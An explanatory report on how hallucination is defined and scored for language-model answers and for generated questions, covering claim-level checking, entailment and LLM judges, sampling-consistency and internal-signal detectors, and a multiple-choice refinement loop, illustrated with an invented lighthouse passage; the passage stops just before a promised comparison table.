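# Hallucination scores for language models, and whether they track answerability and validity

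## What does it mean for a generated question to be valid, answerable or hallucinated?

Some of the text that language models produce is fluent, confident and wrong, and researchers call this hallucination. A hallucination score is a number, usually computed by a program, meant to express how much of an output is hallucinated. Some scores rate a model's answers, while others rate questions that a model has written or estimate how likely a question is to get a false answer from a model.

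People generate questions at scale for teaching, for testing language models and for training them. *Hallucination-Free Automatic Question & Answer Generation for Intuitive Learning* (Wang and Katsaggelos, 2026) reports a persistent shortage of good practice questions, particularly for standardised tests and the sciences. Testing models requires new questions because old test sets leak into training data and stop separating strong models from weak ones. *YourBench* (2025) describes a tool that writes test questions from any documents a user supplies. The tool rebuilt seven subject tests from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, for under $15 in computing costs. For training, *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English* (2023) reports that several models did better after machine-made unanswerable questions were added to their training data. Nobody reads every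 question at these volumes, so people want a score that could replace a human check.

Take an invented passage:

The Harrow Point lighthouse opened in 1871. Ada Lunn, its first keeper, served for nineteen years. Her nephew Tom Lunn succeeded her and stayed until engineers automated the lamp in 1934. The tower stood 24 metres high until 1902, when builders raised it to 30 metres. A storm in 1911 destroyed the keeper's cottage but left the tower undamaged.

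Suppose a model has written five questions on it, each with a key, the answer recorded as correct.

| | Question | Key | Answerable from the passage? | Valid? | What a model that reads the passage will probably do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | When did the Harrow Point lighthouse open? | 1871 | Yes | Yes | Answer correctly |
| Q2 | How high was the tower when Tom Lunn had been keeper for ten years? | 24 metres | Yes, in several steps | Yes | Mostly answer correctly, sometimes say 30 metres |
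| Q3 | How long did Lunn keep the light? | 19 years | No: 19 years for Ada, 44 for Tom | No | Pick one Lunn and answer |
| Q4 | In what year did the tower reopen after the storm of 1911 damaged it? | 1934 | No: the storm did not damage it | No | Usually abstain or correct the premise, sometimes say 1934 |
| Q5 | Who was keeper when the storm destroyed the cottage? | Ada Lunn | Yes: Tom Lunn | No: the key is wrong | Answer "Tom Lunn" and lose the mark |

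### False to the source, or false about the world

A model's answer that Ada Lunn served until 1934 contradicts the passage it was given. The passage neither supports nor refutes an added claim that Tom Lunn was born in Whitby. An answer that there is no lighthouse at Harrow Point contradicts the passage but is true in the real world.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, illustrate the same difficulty with Sherlock Holmes. A passage gives his address as 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination, while a researcher in open-domain question answering might not. They propose that every evaluation declare a reference world (what counts as true), the part of it that the model can see, and a rule for which source takes precedence when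 sources conflict. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

By that rule the Whitby birthplace is unknown, so it is not a hallucination. Liu and colleagues trace an older, stricter usage in summarisation research, where any span that the document doesn't support is a hallucination, even if it is true. In that usage, a hallucination is intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it adds something that can't be verified from the source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) later uses "extrinsic" for output inconsistent with the model's training data, and it separates both kinds of hallucination from factuality, which is correctness about the world. By this definition, a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. *Why Language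 Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats hallucinations as plausible falsehoods.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes that the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures. From here on, this report uses "hallucination" in the broad sense, to mean output that is false, or unsupported by the source it should be based on, but presented as if it were sound.

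### What the score is a score of

The simplest thing to score is an answer, claim by claim, against a source or against the world.

When a question is generated with an answer key, faults can also lie outside the question. Wang and Katsaggelos treat a multiple-choice item as a question, four options, a key and an explanation. They count an item as hallucinated if the explanation contradicts the key, the question is unsolvable or contains something undefined, the explanation gets a fact wrong, or a calculation is wrong. Of these faults, only an unsolvable question is a defect of answerability. An item can have any of the others even when its question is good, as in Q5.

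Hallucination risk is the estimated probability that a given model will answer a question with a hallucination. It can be high even when nothing is wrong with the question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. The question has one right answer, but birthdays follow no pattern a model could learn. By Kalai and colleagues' analysis, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should hallucinate on at least about a fifth of birthdays. Q5, by contrast, is a hallucinated item with low risk, because almost any model that reads the passage will name Tom Lunn.

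### Answerability, and how it fails

A question is answerable if it has a determinate answer supported by the stated source, or by public knowledge if no source is stated. "Who designed the tower?" is unanswerable from a passage that doesn't name the designer, even if a county archive could settle it. The annotators for *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English* were told to rely on the paragraph alone, even if a question might be answerable in general. Adding sources can change whether a question is answerable, and *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examines which questions left unanswered by one Wikipedia article can be answered from other sources.

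Removing the source passage can also make a question unanswerable. In *Can LLMs Design Good Questions Based on Context?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a model answer generated questions with and without the source paragraph. The answers were generally satisfactory with the paragraph, but about a quarter of the questions got no proper answer without it. Without the lighthouse passage, all five questions become unanswerable, because the place does not exist. Bang and colleagues tested 13 models from 2024 on prompts about invented things, such as animals and brands. GPT-4o treated the invented things as real 42% of the time, and Llama 3.1 405B did so 7% of the time.

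The simplest way a question can fail is by leaving out information needed to answer it. Sometimes the missing information is about the asker's own situation. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kg without stating the dog's weight. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) calls this underspecification and distinguishes it from ambiguity. An underspecified request poses a clear problem but lacks a fact needed to solve it, whereas an ambiguous one, such as Q3, leaves unclear which problem the asker means.

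*Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) draws that line differently, counting ambiguous words and names as underspecification, along with expressions whose meaning shifts with perspective or level of detail. How often questions are ambiguous matters more than which label they get. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) audited two sets of questions about pictures and found that 59% of the questions in one and 47% in the other were ambiguous. For example, "How big can this plant become?" could refer to height or diameter. The audit traces most of these faults to templates and automatic question-writing that dropped the qualifier, so ambiguity is a typical fault of generated questions, and they need closer checking for it than hand-written ones.

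A question can also have a false premise, as Q4 does. For the reading benchmark SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions that a given paragraph could not answer. Each question had to look relevant, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer, just as the lighthouse passage contains 1934. In a sample of 100 questions, 21 swapped a name, number or date, 20 used an antonym, 15 asked about something the text excludes, 9 added or removed a negation, and 4 set a condition that nothing in the paragraph meets. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) classifies nearly all the kinds of unanswerable question in SQuAD 2.0 as forms of invalid premise.

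Some questions cannot be answered from any source. "What is the tower's height divided by the number of keepers before 1871?" asks for a division by zero. *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC* (2018) uses the term "entity salad" for questions that combine names from the text, or made-up ones, without making sense. Wang and Katsaggelos formally define "Impossible Question" more broadly, as one whose number of valid answers is not exactly one. Their definition includes a multiple-choice question with two correct options as well as one with none.

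*RefusalBench* (2025) also includes sources that contradict themselves and questions that require finer detail than the source has. Kirichenko and colleagues include matters of opinion and facts that have changed since the model's training, and say that their categories overlap.

### Validity

Validity is the broader judgement of whether competent people accept a question, and its answer key if it has one, as fit for its purpose. In the human check for *YourBench*, twenty annotators judged whether 2,000 generated questions were clear, answerable from the supplied text alone, and sensible, with three annotators per question. To count as valid, a question had to meet all three criteria by majority vote, and about 85% did.

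Q5 would pass that test, because none of the three criteria requires the key to be right. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) does check keys. Its protocol for finding errors in MMLU looks first for unclear questions and options, then for items with no correct option, several correct options, or a wrong key. In a subset of generated keys that Bang and colleagues checked, 2.8% were wrong.

Fitness for purpose is harder to determine because it depends on who is asking. *Edhivo* (2026), a university assessment platform, instructs its model to write questions that have one unambiguously correct answer, test understanding and not just recall, and include wrong options based on common misconceptions. Q1 is valid as a check that someone has read the passage, but an examiner following those instructions would reject it. Q4 would be a good item if its key read "no answer" and its purpose were to test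 abstention, meaning whether a model declines to answer. Answerability is therefore normally one part of validity, but a test of abstention needs some unanswerable questions.

### What models do with such questions

Current models handle many such passage questions well. In *SAGE-QA*, Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, about half of them unanswerable, and told them to abstain where the passage gave no answer. Claude answered 8.5% of the unanswerable questions and Gemini answered 11.3%. These figures depend on contestable labels. Rajpurkar and colleagues sampled 100 questions labelled unanswerable and found that 7 were answerable. An LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade outputs) also accepted over 90% of the answers that Claude and Gemini gave to questions labelled unanswerable.

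Models seem to handle ambiguous questions worse when they aren't warned about the ambiguity. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) gave underspecified queries to research agents, systems that search and write reports, without saying that anything might be missing. Every agent most often answered without noticing the gap. When an agent did notice, it usually stated an assumption and continued, and less often asked the user. The guess that a model will settle on one Lunn for Q3 is based on this result.

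### The statistics

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. When Zhang and colleagues had people and a model rate the same answers, the model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.77, and one person's ratings correlated with another's at 0.85. Correlation doesn't measure whether the two sets of ratings are equally high, so a judge that gave every answer one star more than people did would still correlate perfectly with them. Rank correlation compares only the order. *YourBench* reports a rank correlation of 1 in the MMLU experiment because the models finished in the same order on the new questions as on the originals, although they scored lower on the new ones.

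If an abstention counts as the model flagging a question as unanswerable, precision and recall measure how well it detects unanswerable questions. In the counts from Sekharan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 abstained 4,749 times, and the benchmark labeled 4,584 of those questions unanswerable, so the model's precision was 96.5%. There were 5,010 unanswerable questions in all, so its recall, the share of unanswerable questions it flagged, was 91.5%. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.94.

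Two annotators who mark nearly everything "valid" will agree most of the time by chance. Chance-corrected agreement subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by one minus the chance agreement. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The score can depend heavily on how chance agreement is estimated. *YourBench* reports 0.71 on Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of "valid" ratings. If p was about 0.85, chance agreement was about 0.26 and the annotators actually agreed on roughly 78% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, an older statistic, would estimate chance agreement for two such annotators as p² + (1 − p)², or about 0.75. The same 78% agreement would then score roughly 0.15.

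The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures how well a score separates bad items from good ones without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of bad items caught against the share of good items wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen bad item scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose a risk score gives Q1 to Q5 the values 0.1, 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2. If "bad" means unanswerable (Q3 and Q4), the bad item scores higher in five of the six bad–good pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. If "bad" means invalid (Q3, Q4 and Q5), the bad item scores higher in only four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

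## How is an LLM's answer scored for hallucination?

A program can score an answer by comparing it with a source document or web search results, a reference answer, or more answers from the same model, or by using the probabilities and internal states that the model produced while writing. The choice determines what the score measures. Comparison with a source measures whether the answer is supported, and comparison with a reference answer measures whether it is correct. Both are close to the definition of hallucination. Repeated answers measure only how consistent the model is, and probabilities and internal states measure something like confidence. Taking a high score of either of these last two kinds to mean that an answer is false requires a further assumption.

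### Counting unsupported claims

A long answer is often partly right, so many methods check it claim by claim. According to *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), FActScore was the first to check long texts this way, in 2023, and most later methods use the same three steps. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, each stating one fact. A search retrieves evidence for each claim, unless the user has supplied a source. A model then labels each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. The score is usually the share of claims that the evidence doesn't support.

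Suppose a model summarises the lighthouse passage in ten claims. Eight follow from the passage, but two do not, so the score is 0.2. The unsupported claims are that Tom Lunn was born in Whitby and that the storm of 1911 damaged the tower. Liu and colleagues count only false claims, so under their definition the Whitby claim would not count and the score would be 0.1.

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, built three metrics on this share and applied them to 14 models, using 10,923 prompts across nine tasks. For a response y, let R(y) be 1 if the model answers and 0 if it abstains. The metrics are then:

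- Unsupported share of one response: f(y) = unsupported claims in y ÷ all claims in y
- Hallucination score: the average of f(y) over the prompts where R(y) = 1
- Response ratio: the average of R(y) over all prompts
- Utility score: the average over all prompts of R(y) × (1 − f(y)) if the model should answer, or of 1 − R(y) if it should decline

If a model abstains on two of ten answerable prompts, and 20% of the claims in each of its eight responses are unsupported, its response ratio is 0.8, its hallucination score is 0.2, and its utility is 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64. The abstentions lower the utility but don't affect the hallucination score, which is averaged only over the prompts the model answers. That average gives every response the same weight regardless of length, so a response with one claim, which is unsupported, and a ten-claim response with two unsupported claims average 0.6, although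 only 3 of the 11 claims are unsupported.

The hallucination score can be very misleading when a model should decline to answer. One HALoGEN task asks about a supposedly famous meeting between two people whose lifetimes didn't overlap. The score covers only responses that go along with the meeting, and each of these counts as entirely hallucinated, so all 14 models score 1.0, the worst possible. Yet GPT-4 confirmed only 3 of about 1,500 meetings, and its utility on the same task rounds to 1.0, the best possible.

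These figures also depend on how abstentions are recognised. Ravichander and colleagues search each response for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I don't" and "Unfortunately,". This rule counts "Unfortunately, a storm destroyed the cottage in 1911" as an abstention, even though it is a correct statement about the passage.

Each task needs its own test of support. For code, a program looks up the imported packages in PyPI, the public index of Python packages. For citations, it looks up the paper titles in Semantic Scholar, an academic index. For summaries, a language model compares each claim with the article. A failed check shows hallucination only if the source is complete and anything missing from it is invented, which isn't always the case. For example, the packages counted as hallucinated include `your_module` and `yourapp`, which look like placeholders for the user to replace. The citation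 lookup can also be too lenient, because a real paper passes even if it doesn't support the claim it's cited for.

The metrics also don't measure coverage, meaning whether a response contains everything it should, as Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge. Alpaca 7B, a small model from 2023, imported 29 packages across 1,085 programming prompts and hallucinated none of them. GPT-4 imported 1,348. Both got a utility of 0.96 on the task, although Alpaca seldom wrote a useful program.

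The splitting step can go wrong too. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. Only one claim misstated the response, but 13 made no sense on their own, as would be the case with "He served for nineteen years." Wang and colleagues are more worried that splitting can cut sentences too finely or change their meaning. Even faithful splitting affects the score, because it changes the number of claims. If the model had split the eight supported claims about the lighthouse into sixteen smaller ones, the same summary would score 2 in 18, or 0.11.

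Checking every claim also takes a lot of work, because each one needs evidence and a verdict, and GPT-4's biographies in the HALoGEN tests contained about 37 claims each. ElementCheck, published in August 2026, reduces this work by starting from whole sentences. It discards sentences with nothing to verify, such as opinions. In each remaining sentence, a language model lists the pairs of entities that the sentence links by a checkable fact, and a program treats these pairs as a graph. If the graph is connected and no two entities are more than three links apart, a model judges the whole sentence against ten search snippets. Otherwise it judges each pair separately. The sentence counts as refuted if any pair is refuted, and as supported only if every pair is supported. If pairs remain undecided, the system writes a fuller claim around them, searches again and makes a second judgement.

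Wang and colleagues report that ElementCheck gives more accurate verdicts with five different underlying models than SAFE, VeriScore, FastFact and VeriFastScore, which they treat as the leading methods for long answers. However, sentence-level verdicts aren't interchangeable with claim-level ones. If a sentence contains four true facts and one false one, ElementCheck fails the whole sentence, while HALoGEN counts one of its five claims as unsupported.

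### Entailment models and LLM judges

Natural language inference (NLI) is the long-standing task of deciding whether a text supports a claim. An NLI model takes a premise and a hypothesis and estimates whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). If the lighthouse passage is the premise, the model should label "The storm damaged the tower" a contradiction and "Tom Lunn was born in Whitby" neutral. NLI models are small, so they take little compute to run. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used one with 1.5 billion parameters.

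An LLM judge does the same job from written instructions, usually with one call per claim or per answer. What it measures depends on the prompt. For summaries, Ravichander and colleagues give the judge the article and one claim and ask whether the claim is correct given the article, which measures support. Farquhar and colleagues give GPT-4 the question, the expected answer and the proposed answer, and ask whether the two answers mean the same. This measures correctness, assuming the expected answer is right. *HaluNet* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two by giving the judge the question, the reference answer and any available context, and asking whether these support the proposed answer. Where the evidence is missing or incomplete, the judge relies on what it learned in training.

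The difference matters for Q5, whose key wrongly names Ada Lunn. If a model answers "Tom Lunn", a judge given only the passage should accept it, and one given only the key should reject it. A judge given both has conflicting evidence, and the prompt that Tong and colleagues print has no rule for which takes precedence.

Judges with only two verdicts also treat an abstention as an error. If the reference answer is "24 metres", a judge checking whether the response means the same thing should give "I can't tell from the passage" a "no", as it would a false answer. An NLI model would more naturally label the abstention neutral, but a scorer that merges neutral with contradiction loses that distinction. To separate abstentions from hallucinations, a scorer has to filter out abstentions first, as HALoGEN does, or give the judge a third verdict.

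Before LLM judges, most automatic scores compared wording. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris) describes several. ROUGE counts the words and phrases an output shares with a reference text. Exact match requires the two to be identical, so it would reject "nineteen years" when the key is "19 years". BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, which helps with synonyms, but it can rate two sentences as similar because they share a subject even when they state different facts. *HalluCounter* (Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues, 2025) tested string matching on 500 human-labelled answers before choosing a judge to label its data. String matching agreed with the human label 69.4% of the time, compared with about 90% for each of three LLM judges.

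Another older approach scores a summary with generated questions. One model writes questions about the summary's content, another answers them once from the summary and once from the source, and the score is the share of answers that match. Malin and colleagues warn that the score depends on the quality of the questions. An ambiguous question such as Q3 can get "nineteen years" from one text and "44 years" from the other, which makes a faithful summary look hallucinated.

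### Disagreement among sampled answers

If there is no source and no reference answer, a scorer can sample more answers from the model and check whether they agree with the first. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, assumed that a model's answers will be consistent when they draw on facts from its training and will vary when they are made up. They had GPT-3 write 238 short encyclopaedia articles about people, and then sampled 20 more versions of each at a higher temperature. In the variant that worked best, an LLM judge compares each sentence of the original article with each sample separately, and decides whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average over the 20 samples, and the article's score is the average over its sentences.

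Suppose the sentence is "Tom Lunn was born in Whitby", and the judge returns 15 "No" verdicts, 3 "Yes" verdicts and 2 replies that are neither. The score is (15 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 20 = 0.8. A sample that declines to give a birthplace doesn't support the sentence, so abstentions among the samples raise the score. If the original response and the samples all abstain, the score should be near 0.

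The articles averaged eight sentences, so this variant takes 160 judge calls per article in addition to the 20 samples. Manakul and colleagues found that four samples ranked the articles almost as well as 20. They also tested comparisons that take less compute. One replaces the judge with an NLI model and averages the probability of contradiction. It drops the neutral label, leaving only entailment and contradiction, so a sample that never mentions Tom's birthplace still gets a score between the two. The variant that takes the least compute needs no second model. It looks for the word in the sentence that is rarest across the samples, on the theory that a detail found nowhere else is probably invented. *SelfCheck-Eval* keeps a similar word-frequency score but pools the counts of words with nearly the same meaning.

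Consistency is a stand-in for support, and using it appears to lose some accuracy. When Manakul and colleagues gave the same judge the opening paragraph of each person's Wikipedia article instead of the 20 samples, the correlation with human scores rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

SelfCheckGPT compares one response with the others. Semantic entropy, from Farquhar and colleagues, measures how widely all the answers to a question spread across different meanings. Comparing the exact wording would exaggerate the spread, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. The method therefore samples ten answers and puts two of them in the same cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question. An NLI model or an LLM makes that decision. The score is

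SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where the sum runs over the clusters and p(c) is the probability of cluster c. If the model's token probabilities are available, p(c) comes from them. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) If not, p(c) is simply the share of the samples in the cluster, which Farquhar and colleagues found to work about as well.

Suppose a model answers Q2, about the height of the tower, ten times. Five answers mean 24 metres, three mean 30 metres and two mean that the passage leaves the height open. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30. Ten identical answers give 0, whether they are all "24 metres", which is right, or all "30 metres", which is false.

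Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit and claim to detect only confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so a different random seed would produce a different answer. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may name the right protein variant in one attempt and the wrong one in the next. The definition excludes misconceptions learned from training data because the model repeats them reliably. Using semantic entropy as a hallucination score therefore means assuming that most of the model's errors are unstable. The evidence for this is moderate. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignores meaning. The models were from 2023, and newer ones may have a different mix of stable and unstable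 errors.

The score can also be high when the answer is correct. One of the questions was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of the sampled answers were "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate clusters and flagged a correct answer.

Abstentions need a special rule because ten abstentions with the same meaning form one cluster and give an entropy of 0, the same as ten confident answers. When Farquhar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on biographies, it often declined to answer, so they set the uncertainty to its maximum whenever more than half the answers contained a word or phrase such as "unknown" or "not provided". This rule moves a model that consistently declines from the lowest possible score to the highest, although declining to answer is not a false statement.

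Longer biographies take more computation to score because each claim is scored separately. A language model splits the biography into claims and writes six questions for each claim that the claim might answer. The original model then answers each question three times, which adds 18 answers per claim before any clustering. The claim's score is the average entropy over its six questions. Farquhar and colleagues report that writing well-targeted questions was the hardest step and the main source of errors.

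HalluCounter adds a trained classifier to the sampling approach. The classifier uses NLI scores between the question and each answer, and between each answer and the others, to label each sampled answer. The system flags the question if at least half of the answers are labeled hallucinated. Its confidence score is the share of answers that agree with the overall verdict, so if six of ten answers are labeled hallucinated, the verdict is "hallucinated" with a confidence of 0.6. Urlana and colleagues stress that this rates the model's tendency to hallucinate on a question, not any particular answer. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* builds on semantic entropy and attributes inconsistent answers to training that rewards fluent answering over abstention.

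### Signals from inside the model

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token and choosing one. A model trained on a lot of text about Lionel Messi should give "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a". After "John Smith is a", it should spread the probability over many occupations. Manakul and colleagues used this example to explain two simple scores that served as baselines for SelfCheckGPT. The first is the negative logarithm of each chosen token's probability, using either the average or the maximum over the sentence. The second is the entropy of the model's whole distribution over possible next tokens.

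Suppose an answer has four tokens with probabilities 0.95, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. The average negative log probability is about 0.47, but the highest value is 1.61, at the third token. If that token is the date or name the question asks for, the average obscures much of the uncertainty. A token can also have a low probability because the model splits probability among several wordings of the same fact. Both scores take almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the token probabilities, but the user needs access to those probabilities.

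HaluNet, from December 2025, uses three signals from a single generation: the log probability of each chosen token, the entropy at each token, and the hidden states at one of the model's middle layers. Hidden states are lists of numbers that a model passes from layer to layer, and they carry information about meaning as well as uncertainty. HaluNet averages the first two signals over the answer and runs the hidden states through a small neural network that picks up local patterns. It then weights the three results and combines them into a risk score between 0 and 1.

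Tong and colleagues trained HaluNet on answers that the judge described above labelled as supported or unsupported. The judge was the same model that wrote the answers. It judged each answer three times, and the majority vote decided the label. HaluNet thus learns which internal patterns tend to accompany answers that a judge would label as unsupported. In one example, the question was in what state shippers transport oxygen in bulk. The passage gave the answer "as a liquid", but the model answered with a temperature and a pressure that also appeared in the passage. HaluNet assigned this answer a risk of 0.909. Tong and colleagues intend the scores for ranking answers and did not calibrate them as probabilities, so 0.909 doesn't mean a 91% chance of error.

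The table shows how it compared with other methods when Llama 3 8B answered questions from SQuAD 2.0 with the passage available. The times cover generating the answers and scoring them. P(True) prompts the model to classify its answer as true or false and uses the probability of its reply. The two sampling methods each needed nine extra answers per question.

| Method | What it measures | Seconds per 100 answers | AUROC against judge labels |
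|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Confidence in the next token | 105 | 0.73 |
| P(True) | Confidence in the finished answer | 112 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | Consistency of meaning | 773 | 0.62 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Consistency with samples | 847 | 0.77 |
| HaluNet | Similarity to answers a judge rejected | 98 | 0.84 |

The comparison somewhat favours HaluNet, because the same judge labelled both its training data and the test data. HaluNet still led on 284 answers with human labels, with an AUROC of 0.87. A plain logistic regression trained on the same signals reached 0.84 there, and the best untrained method reached 0.79. More than half of HaluNet's advantage over the untrained methods therefore seems to come from having labelled examples rather than from the network's design. When Qwen3 14B answered the SQuAD questions without the passages, SelfCheckGPT did better than HaluNet, scoring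 0.83 to HaluNet's 0.76.

A detector trained on labels also tends to do worse on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on. For Qwen3 14B on the trivia set TriviaQA, HaluNet's AUROC was 0.89 when it was trained on TriviaQA, but 0.82 when it was trained on either of the other two sets. Training on all three sets removed most of that loss. HaluNet also requires access to the model's hidden states, so it suits models that users run themselves, while the sampling methods also work on commercial models that return only text.

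HaluNet does not treat abstentions separately. A model may write "I don't know" with high confidence in every token, so a score based on probability alone would rate the answer as safe. HaluNet's rating depends on its training labels. If the judge marked an abstention as unsupported by the evidence, HaluNet will have learned to rate similar abstentions as hallucinations.

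## How is a generated question itself scored?

A multiple-choice item offers more places for an error than a plain answer does, and Wang and Katsaggelos combine the four kinds of fault they look for into a single hallucination score. They write an item as MCQ = (q, C, a, e), for question, options, key and explanation, and give each kind of fault an indicator that is either 0 or 1:

- H₁, inconsistency: 1 if the explanation does not entail the key.
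- H₂, "Impossible Question": 1 if the number of valid answers is not exactly one.
- H₃, factual error: 1 if the explanation contains a factual claim that is missing from a reference knowledge base.
- H₄, mathematical error: 1 if any step of the reasoning ends in a conclusion that differs from the correct one.

The score is the weighted sum

H = ω₁H₁ + ω₂H₂ + ω₃H₃ + ω₄H₄,

where the weights add up to 1. Wang and Katsaggelos give no values for the weights. They describe the score as reflecting how severe the errors are, but a 0/1 indicator records only whether a fault is present, so an explanation with one wrong date gets the same H₃ as an explanation with six.

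The definitions leave some gaps. H₃ covers only the explanation, so a false premise in the question, like the storm damage in Q4, can be detected only through H₂. A true claim also counts as an error if the knowledge base lacks it. And H₂ requires one valid answer, but the key doesn't have to be that answer. If the options for Q5 include both Lunns, only Tom is valid, so H₂ is 0 even though the key is Ada. The wrong key can then be detected only through the explanation, for instance through H₁ if the explanation correctly gives Tom as the answer.

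### The objective and the refinement loop

Wang and Katsaggelos present question generation as an optimisation problem, with the goal of minimising hallucination risk (the item's score H, not the chance of a false answer) while maximising validity, answerability and cost-efficiency. But the formula they minimise contains only H. Answerability enters it through H₂, while cost is handled outside it by choosing a cheap model and stopping early. Validity has no term of its own, so a calculus exam question that asks "What is 2 + 2?" and comes with a flawless explanation gets a perfect score of 0.

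They also assume that the four indicators are independent, so that minimising their sum minimises each one. If the model can reach a flawless version of the item, the minimum is 0 whether or not the faults are independent. Independence matters when refinement doesn't reach a flawless version, because a revision can remove one fault and introduce another. The system's design relies on faults being related, since it decides what to check next based on which faults tend to occur together.

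A Generator writes the item, and a Detector checks it and returns feedback naming the most probable kinds of hallucination and their possible sources. The Generator then revises the item, and the Detector either recommends another Detector to check it next or ends the process. Some Detectors are language models and others apply fixed rules. Each revision is MCQ(t+1) = G(MCQ(t), H(t)), where G is the Generator and H(t) is the hallucination score at round t, and a Detector then scores the new version. Refinement stops when H falls below a small threshold ε₁ or changes by less than another small threshold ε₂ between rounds.

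Taken literally, the second stopping rule works poorly with 0/1 indicators. H changes only in jumps, so a revision that fails to fix a fault leaves H unchanged and ends the loop. So does a revision that corrects the arithmetic but makes the question ambiguous, if the weights are equal. The loop can therefore end with an impossible question.

Wang and Katsaggelos tested the system with GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model, on science and mathematics questions in the style of Advanced Placement exams, which American school students take for university credit. They report that, compared with the same system without refinement, the hallucination rate fell by about half after one round and by over 90% after seven. They give no sample size and mention no human judges and no grader other than the detectors. The most natural reading is that the detectors that guided the refinement also graded the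 result, though they don't say so outright.

If so, the 90% reduction covers only faults that the detectors can recognise, and it came after seven rounds of feedback aimed at those faults. A detector that cannot recognise ambiguity would count no ambiguous questions, however many there were. Wang and Katsaggelos argue that detectors hallucinate less than generators because judging a finished item involves less randomness than writing one. That argument is weak because less randomness makes a detector's errors more repeatable but not necessarily rarer. They also say that refinement preserved the questions' educational value and style, but they describe no measurement of either.

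The savings depend on how many rounds an item needs. GPT-4.1-nano costs $0.10 per million tokens, compared with $1.10 for o3-mini, a reasoning model. Seven rounds take at least 15 calls: one to write the item, seven to check it and seven to revise it. If every call used the same number of tokens, those 15 calls would cost more than a single call to o3-mini, but a reasoning model usually writes more tokens per call.

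A larger project did check its LLM judge against outside models. In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a system for writing school English questions, in which a model drafts an item and then criticizes it as a hostile reviewer would. A commercial LLM judge scores the results, and the system turns its verdicts into rules and examples for later prompts. That same judge passed 97.8% of the 9,074 items in the final run. The team then gave 390 items to three models from other vendors, without showing them the first judge's verdicts. In a random subset of these, all four judges accepted at least 96% of the multiple-choice items. The first judge also accepted 96% of the fill-in-the-blank items, but GPT-5.1 accepted 87% and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 67%.

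Cohen's kappa between the first judge and the outside judges was about 0.13 at the failure rate of the real run. It was low partly because failures were rare, which lowers kappa, and partly because the outside judges used different criteria. The outside judges also didn't agree much with one another. Chen and colleagues conclude that the 97.8% shows how many items pass one particular judge and doesn't measure how many are defective. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) evaluated an iterative refinement method without relying on a model's verdict, using a field study of the exams' psychometric quality (how well the questions measure what students know).

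### A sum or a gate

Even with perfect detectors, adding up the indicators can rank items in the wrong order. The table shows scores for three items about the lighthouse, with each indicator weighted 0.25. The gate in the last column rejects any item with H₂ = 1.

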